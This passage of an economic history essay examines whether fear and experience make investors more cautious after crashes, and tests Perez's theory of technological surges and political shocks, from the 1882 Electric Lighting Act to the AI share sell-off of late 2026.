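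Huber, Huber and Kirchler (2020), in *Market shocks and professionals’ investment behavior*, gave 202 financial professionals an investment task in December 2019. They gave the same task to another 113 in the second half of March 2020, after European shares had lost over a third of their value in a month. The first group invested 77% of their money in a risky share and the second group 68%, although both expected similar prices. The second group even considered the share less risky, perhaps because its price swings looked mild compared with those of the real market. Students invested as much during the crash as before it.

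*Risk Preferences at the Time of COVID-19* (Angrisani, Cipriani and colleagues, 2020) found that 48 London traders and portfolio managers did not become less willing to take risks between early 2019 and April 2020. In both tests, they chose how many of 100 boxes to open. Each box added 20 pence, but one unknown box cancelled all the winnings. Opening 50 boxes gives a 50% chance of £10, worth £5 on average, while opening 30 gives a 70% chance of £6, worth £4.20. The traders opened an average of 50 boxes before the pandemic and 53 during it. The choices of 60 students also stayed about the same.

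Angrisani and colleagues conclude that investors required higher returns in the pandemic only because their beliefs had changed. They tested the same people twice, whereas the March 2020 study compared professionals who volunteered during the crash with others who volunteered before it, and the two groups may have differed. The results also make a large increase in caution in the box task unlikely. But traders may treat a risk of a few pounds differently from a risk of millions, and share prices had begun to recover by the time of the second test.

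Professionals' risk aversion may change, but these results leave that far from certain. The evidence that fear causes such a change is weaker. In another experiment, Dorlöchter and Amann (*Risk preferences and economic shocks*, 2021) held people's expectations fixed and found that losing wealth did not make them more risk-averse.

### How fear could deepen a fall

If falling prices do make investors more risk-averse, some will sell, which lowers prices further and frightens others. Suppose every 10% drop causes enough fear to lower prices by another 4%. An initial drop of 10% then leads to further drops of about 4%, 1.6% and so on, bringing the total decline to roughly 17%. Fear would add to a decline in much the same way as forced selling by indebted investors.

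In this example, fear takes effect only after prices fall. Most of the evidence also concerns caution after a fall, because researchers measured it after a real crash or after showing people a picture of one. That evidence therefore cannot explain why railway shares peaked in August 1845 or internet shares in March 2000. The horror film evidence suggests that a fright from outside the market could in principle start the process before prices fall. The pandemic may have been such a fright, but it also gave investors good reason to expect lower profits.

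How far prices fall depends on how long investors expect the caution to last. Guiso and colleagues calculate that a doubling of risk aversion would roughly halve share prices, even if it lasted only a year. That fall seems much too large for a one-year change. Suppose investors require 8% a year on a share, 3% for a safe asset plus 5% for the risk. If the 5% rises to 10% for one year only, the price falls by only about 4%, because the buyer earns the extra return as the price recovers. If the rise is permanent and dividends grow by 3% a year, the price falls by half. A brief panic is therefore not enough to explain losses as large as those at the end of technology booms.

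### Returns that people have lived through

Caution can last for decades, according to Malmendier and Nagel (2009), in *Depression Babies*. The title refers to the belief that people who lived through the Great Depression avoided shares for the rest of their lives. Malmendier and Nagel used surveys of American households to calculate the average stock market return each household had lived through, giving more weight to recent years. Households with low averages were less likely to own shares, and those that did put a smaller part of their savings into them. Returns from early in life still had an effect several decades later.

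To separate the effect of experience from the effects of age and conditions at the time, Malmendier and Nagel looked at how the gap in share ownership between young and old households changed. In the early 1980s, after the poor returns of the 1970s, relatively few young households owned shares. Older households had lived through the same decade but also remembered the good returns of the 1950s and 1960s. By the late 1990s, young households had known mostly rising prices, and relatively many owned shares. The boom in internet shares thus came when many new investors had little experience of a long decline.

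An example shows how such caution could fade. Suppose each person averages the yearly share returns of their lifetime, with weights that decline in a straight line from the most recent year back to the year of birth. Suppose also that shares return 40 percentage points less than usual in one year. A year later, that crash lowers a 30-year-old's average by 2.7 points and a 60-year-old's by 1.3, because the older person has lived through more other years. By the time the younger person is 50, the crash lowers her average by only 0.9 points. The market's caution therefore fades as investors who lived through the crash gain newer experiences, and as people born after it take their place.

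The surveys cannot show whether long-lasting caution comes from a greater dislike of risk or from lower expected returns. The published version of *Depression Babies* found that people who had lived through low returns reported less willingness to take financial risks, but also expected lower returns in future. Malmendier, Pouzo and Vanasco (2020) modelled a market in which each generation forecasts dividends from those it has seen in its lifetime. In such a market, a crash can depress demand for shares for decades without changing anyone's risk aversion.

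Some evidence suggests that experience itself affects people's willingness to take risks. In an experiment reported in *Does Experiencing a Crash Make All the Difference?* (2018), participants who went through a crash held 6% less of their assets in shares than those who did not. But the relationship may depend on where people grew up. Cordes and Dierkes (2017) found in *About depression babies and red diaper babies* that economic growth over a person's lifetime predicted share ownership among people raised in West Germany, but not among those raised under communism in the East.

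Malmendier and Nagel studied returns on the whole stock market, so their results may not apply to a crash in one industry. British investors returned to railways in the 1840s and again in the 1860s without waiting for a new generation. In the 1840s, the success of earlier lines may have influenced investors more than the memory of the 1830s crash.

### Bubbles in the laboratory

Researchers can use experimental markets to study how investors learn from crashes, because they know exactly what the shares are worth. In 1988 the economists Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams reported that participants in such markets regularly produced bubbles. In a typical version, a share pays an average dividend of 24 cents in each of 15 periods and is then worthless. It is worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents before the last dividend, which participants have enough information to calculate.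 Yet prices often rise far above this value before they crash. When the same people trade again in the same kind of market, the bubbles shrink, and by the third time they have usually almost disappeared.

Hussam, Porter and Smith (2008), in *Thar She Blows*, took traders who had already learned to trade near the correct value, gave the market much more cash and made the dividends more uncertain. A bubble formed again. They concluded that experience prevents bubbles only while conditions stay much the same.

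A new technology changes conditions in this way, since nobody knows what profits it will bring and money often flows in. Investors who had learned to distrust one kind of share might therefore still join the next boom. The comparison is loose, though, because the value of a share in the laboratory falls on a fixed schedule, while investors in a technology boom have to guess what shares are worth.

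A large replication project supports the role of experience in experimental asset markets much more than the role of emotion. In *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2025) ran 166 new markets with 1,544 participants to test 17 earlier claims. They reproduced only 3 of the 14 results originally reported as statistically significant. They failed to reproduce a finding that bubbles grew larger when traders watched exciting film clips beforehand. According to FORRT's *Thar She Blows*, an entry in a database of replications, the same project found strong evidence that overpricing shrinks when people trade in a second market.

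### Caution about money and caution about machines

All these experiments and surveys concern money. Guiso and colleagues cite a German survey in which people who avoided one kind of risk also tended to avoid others, with correlations of around 0.5. Because these correlations compare different people, they do not imply that someone who loses money on railway shares will become less willing to live beside a railway line.

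The horror film comes closest to connecting the two, but in the opposite direction, because a scene of physical danger made students more careful with money. A financial loss might also make people more afraid of accidents. But a shareholder who has lost half her savings in a railway also has a reason to oppose costly safety rules, which would reduce the dividends she still hopes for.

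## Perez's theory of the crash as a turning point

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, the Venezuelan economist Carlota Perez (2002) argues that a crash is a normal stage in the spread of a technological revolution. It comes about midway, after investors have paid for the new industries but before most people have benefited from them. Her theory addresses why new laws and long periods of growth followed some of the great crashes, which losses and fear do not explain, even if they make investors cautious. It also connects investors' retreat with a change in public opinion, although the public in her account objects more to lost jobs, unequal incomes and financial abuses than to physical hazards.

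### Five surges

Perez defines a technological revolution as a cluster of linked technologies that can transform the whole economy. It generally includes a cheap new input, such as oil or microchips, and a new infrastructure, such as railways or the internet. She counts five revolutions since 1771 and calls the spread of each a great surge of development. The four completed surges lasted about 40 to 70 years.

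A surge begins with irruption, when new companies attract money that has few good uses left in the mature industries of the previous revolution. In the frenzy that follows, investors put in far more than the new industries can use well. Irruption and frenzy make up the installation period. The deployment period comes after a crash and a turning point. It starts with synergy, when growth spreads to most industries and more people share in it, and ends in maturity, when markets fill up and investors again have money to spare.

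Financiers lead the installation period because they can move their money quickly, while established companies have skills and equipment that suit the old methods. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter explained growth by waves of innovation paid for with credit, but he had dismissed reckless banking and speculative manias as random events that he could leave out of his model. Perez, in *Finance and Technical Change*, treats them as a regular part of the process.

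Her 2002 book gives approximate dates for each phase:

| Surge | Irruption | Frenzy | Turning point | Synergy | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1771 to early 1780s | Late 1780s to early 1790s | 1793–97 | 1798–1812 | 1813–29 |
| Steam and railways | 1829 to late 1830s | 1840s | 1848–50 | 1850–57 | 1857–73 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875–84 | 1884–93 | 1893–95 | 1895–1907 | 1908–18 |
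| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908–20 | 1920–29 | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the US | 1943–59 | 1960–74 |
| Information and communications | 1971–87 | 1987–2001 | From 2001 | | |

### How the frenzy ends and deployment begins

In Perez's account, high early profits in the new industries lead investors to expect similar returns everywhere. They bid up shares and property until paper wealth no longer reflects what the economy produces. Suppose share values rise by 25% a year while the profits behind them rise by 10%. After five years, investors are paying 1.9 times as much for each pound of profit as they did at the start.

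Social tension builds at the same time. The gains go to a minority, so too few people can afford the goods that the new industries could mass-produce. Workers and regions that depended on the old industries lose out, and populist politicians win their support. Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, describes the support for Hitler and for communism in the 1930s as extreme cases of this reaction.

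Perez's theory explains why a frenzy becomes vulnerable to a crash, but not what triggers the crash. It gives no ratio of prices to profits, and no degree of inequality, at which a frenzy must stop, and no such threshold is known. Other theories, such as Minsky's account of debt, address the trigger.

According to Perez, a crash leads to prosperity only if governments act. The crash discredits financiers, so voters and politicians accept regulation that they would have rejected in the boom. Governments then have to direct investment back towards production and help create demand for what is produced. If they don't, the turning point drags on. In the 1930s, factories could make far more cars and appliances than households could buy. Later, the welfare state gave households steadier incomes, the growth of suburbs created demand for cars and appliances, and the Bretton Woods system of international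 monetary rules made trade more stable.

This part of the theory relies heavily on one case. The long American boom followed the reforms of the 1930s, but it also followed a world war that created full employment, left households with savings and damaged foreign competitors. This case alone cannot show how much of the boom came from the reforms. Perez also claims that governments determine the outcome, so her theory predicts only an opportunity for prosperity.

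### Where the booms fall in her scheme

The internet boom fits Perez's dates best. It came at the end of the frenzy phase of her fifth surge, and the crash of 2000 led directly into her turning point. The American boom of the 1920s also ended when the fourth frenzy did, but its utility companies sold electricity, which she places in the third surge. She can reply that electricity reached most homes and factories only in the fourth surge, as part of its infrastructure.

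The British railway boom fits Perez's theory less well. Railway shares fell from August 1845 to April 1850, so her turning point of 1848 to 1850 covers only the end of the decline. For 1929 and 2001, by contrast, she dates the start of the turning point to the peak in prices or soon after. Even an investor who fully understood the theory could not have known whether the turning point would come before or after most of the losses.

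Some crashes came well before or after a surge's turning point. British electric lighting shares collapsed in 1882, during the irruption phase of the third surge and eleven years before its turning point. The railway mania of the 1860s came during the maturity phase of the second surge. These cases do not refute Perez, because she does not claim that every bubble marks a turning point. But someone living through a crash in one industry cannot assume it is the one her theory describes.

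### Whether the dates came after the facts

Roehner (2003) reviewed Perez's book enthusiastically but pointed out that five cases are very few. A theory with more than five adjustable features can fit five cases whether or not it is true. Perez can adjust the start of each revolution, the length of each phase and the choice of which crash counts. Roehner also noted that most of the book's six tables contain descriptions instead of data, and he suggested testing the pattern on many smaller revolutions within single industries, such as nylon or jet airliners.

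Perez describes her method in the book as a series of experiments. She identified a possible event in the sequence, then looked for it in the same phase of each other surge. But she already knew how each surge had turned out, and extending a phase by a few years may bring in an event that was missing from it. The starting dates are also a matter of judgment. In the book, Perez dates the start of the mass-production revolution to 1908, with Ford's Model T, but in her 2024 essay she dates it to 1913, with Ford's assembly line.

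Scholars who share much of Perez's approach have dated the waves differently. Louçã (2019) had written a history of long waves with Chris Freeman, the economist who wrote the preface to Perez's book. Louçã places the years since the 1970s in the long decline of the fourth wave, while Perez places them in the fifth surge. Their disagreement is more awkward because both blame institutions that no longer suit the technology, an explanation that evidently fits either set of dates.

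Economic statistics cannot easily settle such disputes. Earlier researchers looked for Kondratiev waves, supposed cycles of about half a century in prices and output. In *From long waves to great surges*, Perez (2015) replaced these with surges, which describe how a technological revolution spreads through the economy and society. Slow growth in total output therefore does not contradict her theory, because new industries may be booming while old ones shrink. The change makes sense historically, but it removes one way the theory could have been shown to be wrong.

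### The long wait after 1929 and after 2000

The length of the turning point is the theory's biggest difficulty. In *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, Perez (2012) puts the start of the Victorian boom two years after the railway panic. The dates in her book imply a 14-year delay in the United States after 1929. By late 2026 the fifth surge had been at its turning point for 25 years, longer than the whole installation period of any of the first three surges. Perez attributes the variation to how well governments responded. That is plausible, but it means no length of delay could count against the theory.

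The 2008 crash also complicated Perez's theory. She had dated the turning point from 2001, but later described the internet crash and the 2008 financial crisis as a double bubble. In her account, the internet boom at least left enough fibre-optic cable to bring hundreds of millions of people online. She argued that money from Asian exporters then flowed into Western credit and housing, and that the second collapse destroyed the faith in unregulated markets that had survived the first. In a 2013 article, she compared the recession that followed to the 1930s and called for equivalents of the New Deal and Bretton Woods.

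Perez's 2002 scheme gave readers no reason to expect a second, larger crash. In a review published in January 2003, Roehner placed the economy in the synergy phase, concluding that the turning point was already over. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, still holds a similar view. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2022), Thompson admires the theory but argues that the deployment of the internet has already begun. He sees the spread of smartphones and cloud computing after 2002 as much of the deployment that Perez is still waiting for.

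In a 2022 essay listed in her *Articles and Blogs*, Perez gives six reasons for the delay, of which three concern the nature of the digital revolution and three concern its circumstances. The main ones are China's role and a global financial system that has separated from the real economy. These may be good explanations, but she offered them after the delay had occurred.

In *Technological Revolutions* (2021), Perez and Murray Leach offer a more general defence, arguing that such frameworks cannot be judged correct or incorrect because each divides history to suit its own question. This is a fair defence of a way of organizing history, but accepting it means giving up any claim that the pattern is strong enough to support a forecast.

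The best evidence for Perez's theory is a prediction she made in 2002, when many investors had given up on internet companies. She argued that the information revolution was only halfway through its life and that its widest use was still to come. The later spread of the technology proved her right, but by her own account, the broadly shared prosperity she thought possible has not arrived.

### Technologies that produced no bubble

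Perez studied revolutions that had large bubbles, which makes it hard to learn from her cases why bubbles form. For their book *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), which shares its title with Abreu and Brunnermeier's paper, Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch compared technologies that had bubbles with technologies that didn't. They examined 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, using price records and old newspapers to find out who invested and how those investors expected to make money.

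They conclude that four conditions together make a bubble more likely:

- Nobody knows which companies will profit from the technology, or how.
- Investors can buy shares in "pure-play" companies, whose fortunes depend almost entirely on it.
- A simple story leads many people to the same optimistic belief.
- Inexperienced investors are able to buy.

The internet boom met all four. The online toy shop eToys had revenue of $30 million in 1999, as much as its rival Toys "R" Us took in a single day, yet in February 2000 investors valued it at $7.7 billion, 35% more than the rival. The story was that a company should grow first and find profits later. Many professional investors were new too. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments between 1990 and 1994, but by 2000 recent entrants made 40%. So inexperience could have mattered even though Griffin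 and colleagues found that institutions did most of the buying.

The telephone was just as important an invention, but at first the public could hardly invest in it. In 1879 National Bell, the company that held Alexander Graham Bell's patents, struggled to sell $100 shares for $50. After it settled a dispute with its main rival, Western Union, the last shares in the issue sold for $600. Only 338 people owned the company, and 12 of them held 56% of the shares. Even the average small holding had a face value of about three years' pay for an ordinary worker. Trading became easier in 1881, and shares in the successor company rose from $145 that October to $296 in March 1883, then fell to $150 by the summer of 1884. Goldfarb and Kirsch do not decide whether this was a bubble.

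The telephone also shows that resolving uncertainty need not end a boom. The settlement with Western Union removed a major doubt, and the share price rose twelvefold. Speculation is likely to end badly only when investors learn that profits will be smaller than they had assumed, arrive later, or go to others.

In their comparison, Goldfarb and Kirsch call a rise and fall in prices a bubble only if many novices were investing and an identifiable story accompanied it. They then list novices and stories among the causes of bubbles, so part of their result follows from their definition. Asking what predicts large price rises and falls of any kind would be a stricter test. They also chose the innovations they compared from the literature on long waves, which concentrates on technologies that turned out to matter, so technologies that attracted heavy investment and then failed are probably missing.

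Even so, the comparison weakens the idea that bubbles follow from a technology's place in a historical cycle. They seem to depend a great deal on whether the public can buy shares in companies that rely on the new technology alone, which in turn depends on stock market rules and on when companies decide to sell shares. Anthropic's flotation let ordinary investors buy shares in a company that depends on AI alone.

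### A race between building and learning

In Perez's theory, a crash can clear the way for progress. Caballero's model of the AI boom, in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), suggests that a crash can also prevent progress, depending on when it comes. The economy he describes could settle permanently with either a small or a large stock of capital. With enough AI capital, machines do many tasks that workers used to do, and more income goes to the owners of capital. In the model, the owners save a larger share of their income as they become richer, and with so much saving available they accept lower returns. A large capital stock can then sustain itself on returns that would have been too low to build it.

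Investors who judge returns correctly never get the economy there from a small capital stock, because AI capital does not yet pay enough. They have to overestimate its returns for a time. That raises share prices, which encourages companies to build. For a long-lasting belief, the return that investors will in fact accept is

accepted return = (normal required return − imagined extra return) / (1 + strength of saving motive × wealth)

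Suppose AI capital pays 4% a year after wear, and investors with no wealth would require 8%. As wealth rises, the required return falls to 8% divided by 1.5 when an index of wealth is at 50, by 1.75 at 75, and by 2 at 100. At 50, investors who judge returns correctly require 5.3%, which is more than AI capital pays, so the large economy is out of reach. If they imagine an extra return of 2 percentage points, they accept (8 − 2) / 1.5, or 4%. At 75, an error of 1 point is enough. At 100, they require only 4% without any error.

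The capital has to be built quickly, because investors gradually learn that the extra return they expect does not exist. Suppose they first expect 3 extra points. If they learn slowly, the error might shrink to 2 points after five years and 1 point after twenty. If they learn five times as fast, it shrinks to 2 points after one year and 1 point after four. In either case, the index has to reach 50 by the time the error is 2 points and 75 by the time it is 1 point. If building falls behind, share prices drop, investment dries up and the economy returns to its small capital stock. If the index passes 100 in time, share prices still fall when investors see their mistake, but the economy keeps the capital. Workers then earn higher wages, although their share of total income is smaller, and the investors who financed the boom bear the losses.

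Caballero changed his view of the boom's rationality during 2026. In the abstract of the first version of his paper, in January, he described such booms as rational but fragile, lasting only while investors' beliefs remained coordinated. The danger in that version was a sudden loss of confidence, much as in Abreu and Brunnermeier's theory. In the July revision, investors have to be too optimistic for a while, and the boom ends because disappointing news corrects their beliefs.

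The model shows that such an outcome is possible. Caballero's numbers are illustrative, so they cannot establish whether the AI build-out has passed the threshold, or whether one exists. The result also depends on owners saving a larger share of their income as they grow richer. Otherwise, the economy would normally have only one resting point, and the extra capital from a boom would eventually disappear.

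Much of the capital in an AI boom also wears out quickly. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment depreciates by 25% a year, so without replacement the stock would lose half its value in about two and a half years. Railway lines and fibre-optic cables lasted long enough for later owners to buy them cheaply and use them. In Caballero's large economy, the gain lasts because companies are willing to keep replacing what they have built, so an early crash could leave much less behind than the crash of 2000 did.

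### Perez on the AI boom

Carlota Perez expects the AI boom to end in a crash. Since 2025 she has said that she has seen no golden age without a crash, and the *Financial Times* headlined an August 2025 article about her work "Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI". The same month, in a remark reproduced on her website, she referred to the crashes in earlier cycles and said that "what we are experiencing today" is "no different".

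Perez's cases support only the narrower claim that a crash came before each of the four golden ages she identifies. That order follows partly from her definition, since she defines a golden age as the period after a turning point. Crashes without a golden age are also common. Examples include the British lighting crash of 1882 and, on her own reading, the crashes of 2000 and 2008.

Perez's 2024 essay presents AI as a possible third stage of the information revolution, after microprocessors and the internet, rather than a new technological revolution, because AI needs both to work. She compares it to plastics, which spread through almost every industry from the 1930s but belonged to the age of oil and mass production, and to electricity, which needed cheap steel for its machines and cables. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that she gave him the same answer when he asked whether AI was the start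 of a sixth revolution.

Perez's stronger argument against treating AI as a separate surge is that a revolution requires a whole cluster of new technologies, and that AI still belongs to the digital cluster. AI's dependence on earlier inventions is a weak reason, because cars needed cheap steel and she still counts them as part of a new revolution. She allows that AI may prepare the way for a sixth revolution, perhaps together with biotechnology and new materials, as early computers did for the fifth.

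When to expect a crash depends on whether AI began a new surge or belongs to the fifth. Battelle Media's *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?* (2025) is subtitled "Much Depends on the Answer". In Perez's table, turning points came 18 to 30 years after the start of a surge. If AI began a new surge with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the turning point would come between 2040 and 2052. If the surge began with the advances in image recognition of 2012, it would come between 2030 and 2042. If AI belongs to the fifth surge, the turning point began in 2001 and the table gives no date for another crash.

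Perez also has to explain why a surge that has already had its great crash should have another. The reason implied in her 2024 essay is that governments did not reform finance after 2008 as they had after 1929, so capital markets still work "like a global casino" and investors still behave as they do in a frenzy. Another crash would give governments another chance to reform finance, but they could miss it again.

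## How political decisions unsettle investors

In Perez's account, governments play their main role after a crash. They can also act during a boom. A ruling, a law or an election result can lower the profits investors expect or leave them unsure what the rules will be, and this may end the boom.

A limit on profits lowers a share's price most when that price depends on a chance of very large profits. Suppose again that a share trades at 33.3 because investors think it equally likely to be worth 50, if a technology does well, or 16.7, if it does badly. If a law limits profits so that the share would be worth only 25 in the good case, its price falls to 20.8, a loss of more than a third, even though the law changes nothing if the technology does badly.

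Some of that loss may come before the law passes. If investors already see an even chance of it passing, the share trades at 27.1 beforehand, and only half of the fall is left for the day itself. In general,

price change on the day = (1 − probability investors had given the decision) × full effect

A political decision that everyone expects hardly moves prices when it comes. A complete surprise moves them all at once, but it cannot have caused a fall that began earlier. Comparing the dates of the decision and the fall is therefore a useful first test of whether one caused the other.

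| Decision | Date of decision | When prices peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Electric Lighting Act, Britain | Draft bill April 3, 1882; law August 18 | Mid-May to early June 1882 |
| Refusal of the Boston Edison share split | October 11, 1929 | September 1929 |
| Antitrust ruling against Microsoft | April 3, 2000 | March 10, 2000 |
| US midterm elections | November 3, 2026 | October 2026 |

### The Electric Lighting Act of 1882

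Many historians have blamed the Electric Lighting Act for the British electrical industry's poor start. Under the Act, the Board of Trade, a government department, could give a company the sole right to supply electricity in an area. After a fixed period, the local authority could buy the company out for the market value of its equipment, paying nothing for future profits. The draft bill set this period at seven years, but the House of Commons raised it to 15 and the House of Lords to 21.

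The length of that period mattered a great deal. Kennedy and Delargy's best estimate of the return on British shares at the time is 6% a year. At that rate, 67% of the value of a steady, perpetual income comes from the years after the seventh, 42% from those after the fifteenth, and 29% from those after the twenty-first. If fear of a forced sale drove the price of the lighting shares, it should have fallen when the draft came out and recovered as Parliament softened the terms.

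Kennedy and Delargy checked this with an event study, which compares a share's return around a decision with the return predicted by its usual relationship to the market. In the weeks after the draft appeared, Brush and Hammond shares did far better than predicted. At the end of May the bill went to the Lords with the period extended to 15 years. The shares did worse than predicted in the following week, then surged to their peak in early June. The Act passed in August, but the shares had been doing badly since the end of June, so the final law came too late to have caused the fall. The harshest version of the law was public during the steepest part of the rise.

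Kennedy and Delargy call this evidence fragile because lighting shares had almost no measurable relationship to the railways, banks and gas companies in their market index, so predicting share prices from the index was little better than assuming no change. Still, the study covers several dates, and prices did not move on any of them as they would have if investors had feared the Act.

Observers at the time also had other explanations. On May 20, 1882, *The Economist* reported that Brush's paid-up capital had lost £600,000 of its £1,721,000 market value in a few days. It expected competition to keep shareholders from getting rich and did not mention the bill. Short sellers were spreading rumours that Brush's patents were weak. Financiers blamed the Act only later, when they had an obvious reason to blame it rather than the market in which they had made their money.

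The Act may still have prolonged investors' caution. In their later study, Kennedy and Delargy found that it inhibited investment, with important exceptions, and that electrification began in earnest only after Parliament amended the Act in 1888. Some shareholders still did well from forced sales. Shareholders in the fourteen companies that local authorities bought from them before 1914 earned an average of nearly 13% a year, according to Kennedy and Delargy. Shareholders in three others received nothing because the authorities bought those companies from liquidators.

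### The Boston Edison refusal of October 1929

After trading ended on Friday, October 11, 1929, the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities refused to let the Edison Electric Illuminating Company of Boston split each of its shares into four. A split has little economic importance, since four shares at a quarter of the price are worth the same as one. Investors had more reason to worry about the department's explanation. According to Bierman, the department said the shares were not worth their price, told the company to charge less for electricity, and warned that the public would take over utilities that tried to "gobble up all profits available". The refusal was unexpected, according to *Business*, a report in Time that month.

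Boston Edison shares fell $15 on Friday to close at $360, then fell another 9% on Monday to $328. Bierman argues that the threat was serious because regulators normally allow a utility only a fair return on its book value, so its shares should trade close to that value. Boston Edison's book value was $164 a share, but its price had reached $440 that summer. If investors required 8% a year and expected no growth, that price was justified only if the company earned about $35 a share each year, or more than 21% of book value. Other large utilities traded at more than three times their book value, so they had as much to lose if their own regulators followed Massachusetts.

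The next week, Boston's city council called for public ownership of the company. A committee appointed by New York's governor, Franklin Roosevelt, was also examining how that state regulated utilities. On October 16 an index of twenty leading utilities fell by 6%. The general panic began on October 24.

The refusal can't explain why the market stopped rising, because the Dow Jones Industrial Average had already peaked on September 3. The utility index also lost almost as many points on October 3 as it did on October 16. Bierman thinks the earlier drop may have followed a remark by the British chancellor, Philip Snowden, about an "orgy of speculation" in America. Still, the refusal came early enough to have helped turn the decline into a panic. Irving Fisher, in *The stock market crash*, also called it an important factor.

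The case rests mainly on dates and press reports, and the press reports conflict. *The New York Times* left utility regulation out of its October 20 list of pressures on the market. Utility shares fell only slightly more than industrial shares between the end of September and the end of November, 55% against 48%. Regulation could have caused most of the general decline only indirectly, for instance by forcing indebted owners of utility shares to sell other shares too. Bierman himself warns that assigning blame is difficult even decades later.

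### The Microsoft ruling of April 2000

On April 3, 2000, the federal judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled that Microsoft had broken antitrust law to protect its monopoly in personal computer operating systems. Microsoft's shares fell about 14% that day and the Nasdaq Composite fell almost 8%. The judge published the ruling after trading had closed, so if the case moved prices that day, it did so through the news two days earlier that settlement talks had failed.

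By then the Nasdaq had been falling for three weeks and was 9% below its peak. Microsoft made up roughly a tenth of the index, so the drop in its shares accounts for only about 1.4 percentage points of the index's fall that day. A ruling against Microsoft might have helped some of its rivals, yet internet shares had one of their worst days of the crash.

An earlier decision in the same case makes the ruling look even less important. On November 5, 1999, Jackson published his finding that Microsoft held a monopoly and had used it to harm competitors, which made the later ruling likely. The Nasdaq rose more than 60% over the next four months. Investors may have become more easily alarmed by April, or commentators may have blamed the case for a fall that was already under way.

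### The sell-off of autumn 2026

AI shares were falling before Americans voted on November 3, 2026. Nvidia had reached a record value of about $5.7 trillion around the start of October. By the election, chip shares worldwide were down 20%, according to *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms* (Mawson, 2026). The day before the vote, Remsburg (2026) asked in *The AI Selloff Meets Election Day* whether a brutal week for AI would get worse.

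The Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Voters also approved most of 41 ballot measures to slow the construction of data centres, and candidates sceptical of further building won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

The S&P 500 gained 1.6% the day after the midterm election, and the Dow gained 3%, its best post-midterm performance in 44 years (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). Investors seemed to hope that a divided government would mean steadier policy. The price of oil fell by more than 8%. But shares in companies that supply data centres fell too. Vistra, a power producer, lost 14%, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, lost 13%. Nvidia slipped by 3%, while some of the largest technology companies rose.

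Asian markets fell overnight, and the selling spread to the American market on Thursday, November 5. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq Composite 5.5%, which left the Nasdaq 11.9% below its October record. Nvidia lost 9.3%, AMD 17.3% and CoreWeave 9.8% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost between 2% and 4%.

The VIX rose by more than 65% to 27.45. That level corresponds to typical daily moves of about 1.7% in the S&P 500, up from about 1% the day before. The day's fall was therefore more than four times the typical move that option prices had implied. The S&P 500 still ended Thursday only 2.8% below its election-day close, because it had risen on Wednesday.

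Chip shares regained 4% on Friday, but the slide soon resumed. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's flotation, AI shares fell in Asia, Europe and America. SoftBank, a major backer of OpenAI, lost 14.5%, according to Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026). The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, fell by more than 4% five days later. By the beginning of December, the Dow had risen for seven trading days in a row while the Nasdaq 100 fell. The German market report *Wall Street Schluss* (2026) described this as a flight from AI into defensive shares.

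On December 4 the Nasdaq Composite fell another 2.4% to 24,187 and the S&P 500 fell 1.5% to 7,297, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Both indexes were then less than 1% below their November 5 closes. The Nasdaq was about 12% below its record, a small loss compared with those that ended earlier technology booms. It was too early to call the sell-off a regime shift.

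### Data-centre limits, financing costs and doubtful returns

Many commentators blamed voters' rejection of data centres for the losses in technology stocks, and *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) also linked the two. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the American data-centre capacity planned for 2028.

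Limits on construction explain Wednesday's pattern well, because a supplier loses orders when building slows, while a large cloud company spends less and may face less competition for the capacity it already owns. The size of Thursday's losses is harder to explain this way. If orders for American data centres in 2028 made up a tenth of a chip maker's value, permanently losing 30% of those orders would lower its value by 3%, far less than the 17% that AMD lost. To justify such a fall, investors would have had to expect the limits to last for years or spread widely.

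Another common explanation for the losses was financing costs. Brian Levitt, a strategist at the fund manager Invesco, wrote that interest rates had risen for much of the year, making new projects harder to justify. But ten-year government bond yields fell from 4.90% to 4.84% on November 5 and from 5.08% to 5.02% on December 4. Rising yields may have left AI shares vulnerable, but they did not trigger the losses on either day. Investors also worried that Nvidia would stop financing the smaller cloud companies that buy its chips, according to Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies.

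A third group of explanations concerned profits. Robert Castellano, a technology analyst quoted by Mawson, thought investors had moved from rewarding announcements of new data centres to asking whether the centres would be profitable. Shares in the chip designers Qualcomm and Arm each fell about 11% on November 5 after weak technology earnings. On December 4, investors had reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% that day after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. In November, however, Wood saw no compelling evidence that AI spending had peaked.

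Norton and Carpentier, in *State Street Inv. M.: midterm accentuano correzione gia' in corso*, argue that the midterm elections sped up a fall in AI shares that high spending and doubts about revenue had already started. This is plausible, though State Street manages investments and so has an interest in telling clients that the long-term case for AI is intact.

Norton and Carpentier also note that investors had increasingly expected a Democratic victory, and that its size made the consequences for AI clearer. Politics may therefore have caused some of October's fall too. One test would be whether chip shares fell on days when the Democrats' chances improved. Without such a test, the political explanation is too easy to defend, because it can account for falls both before and after the vote.

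### What an event study adds

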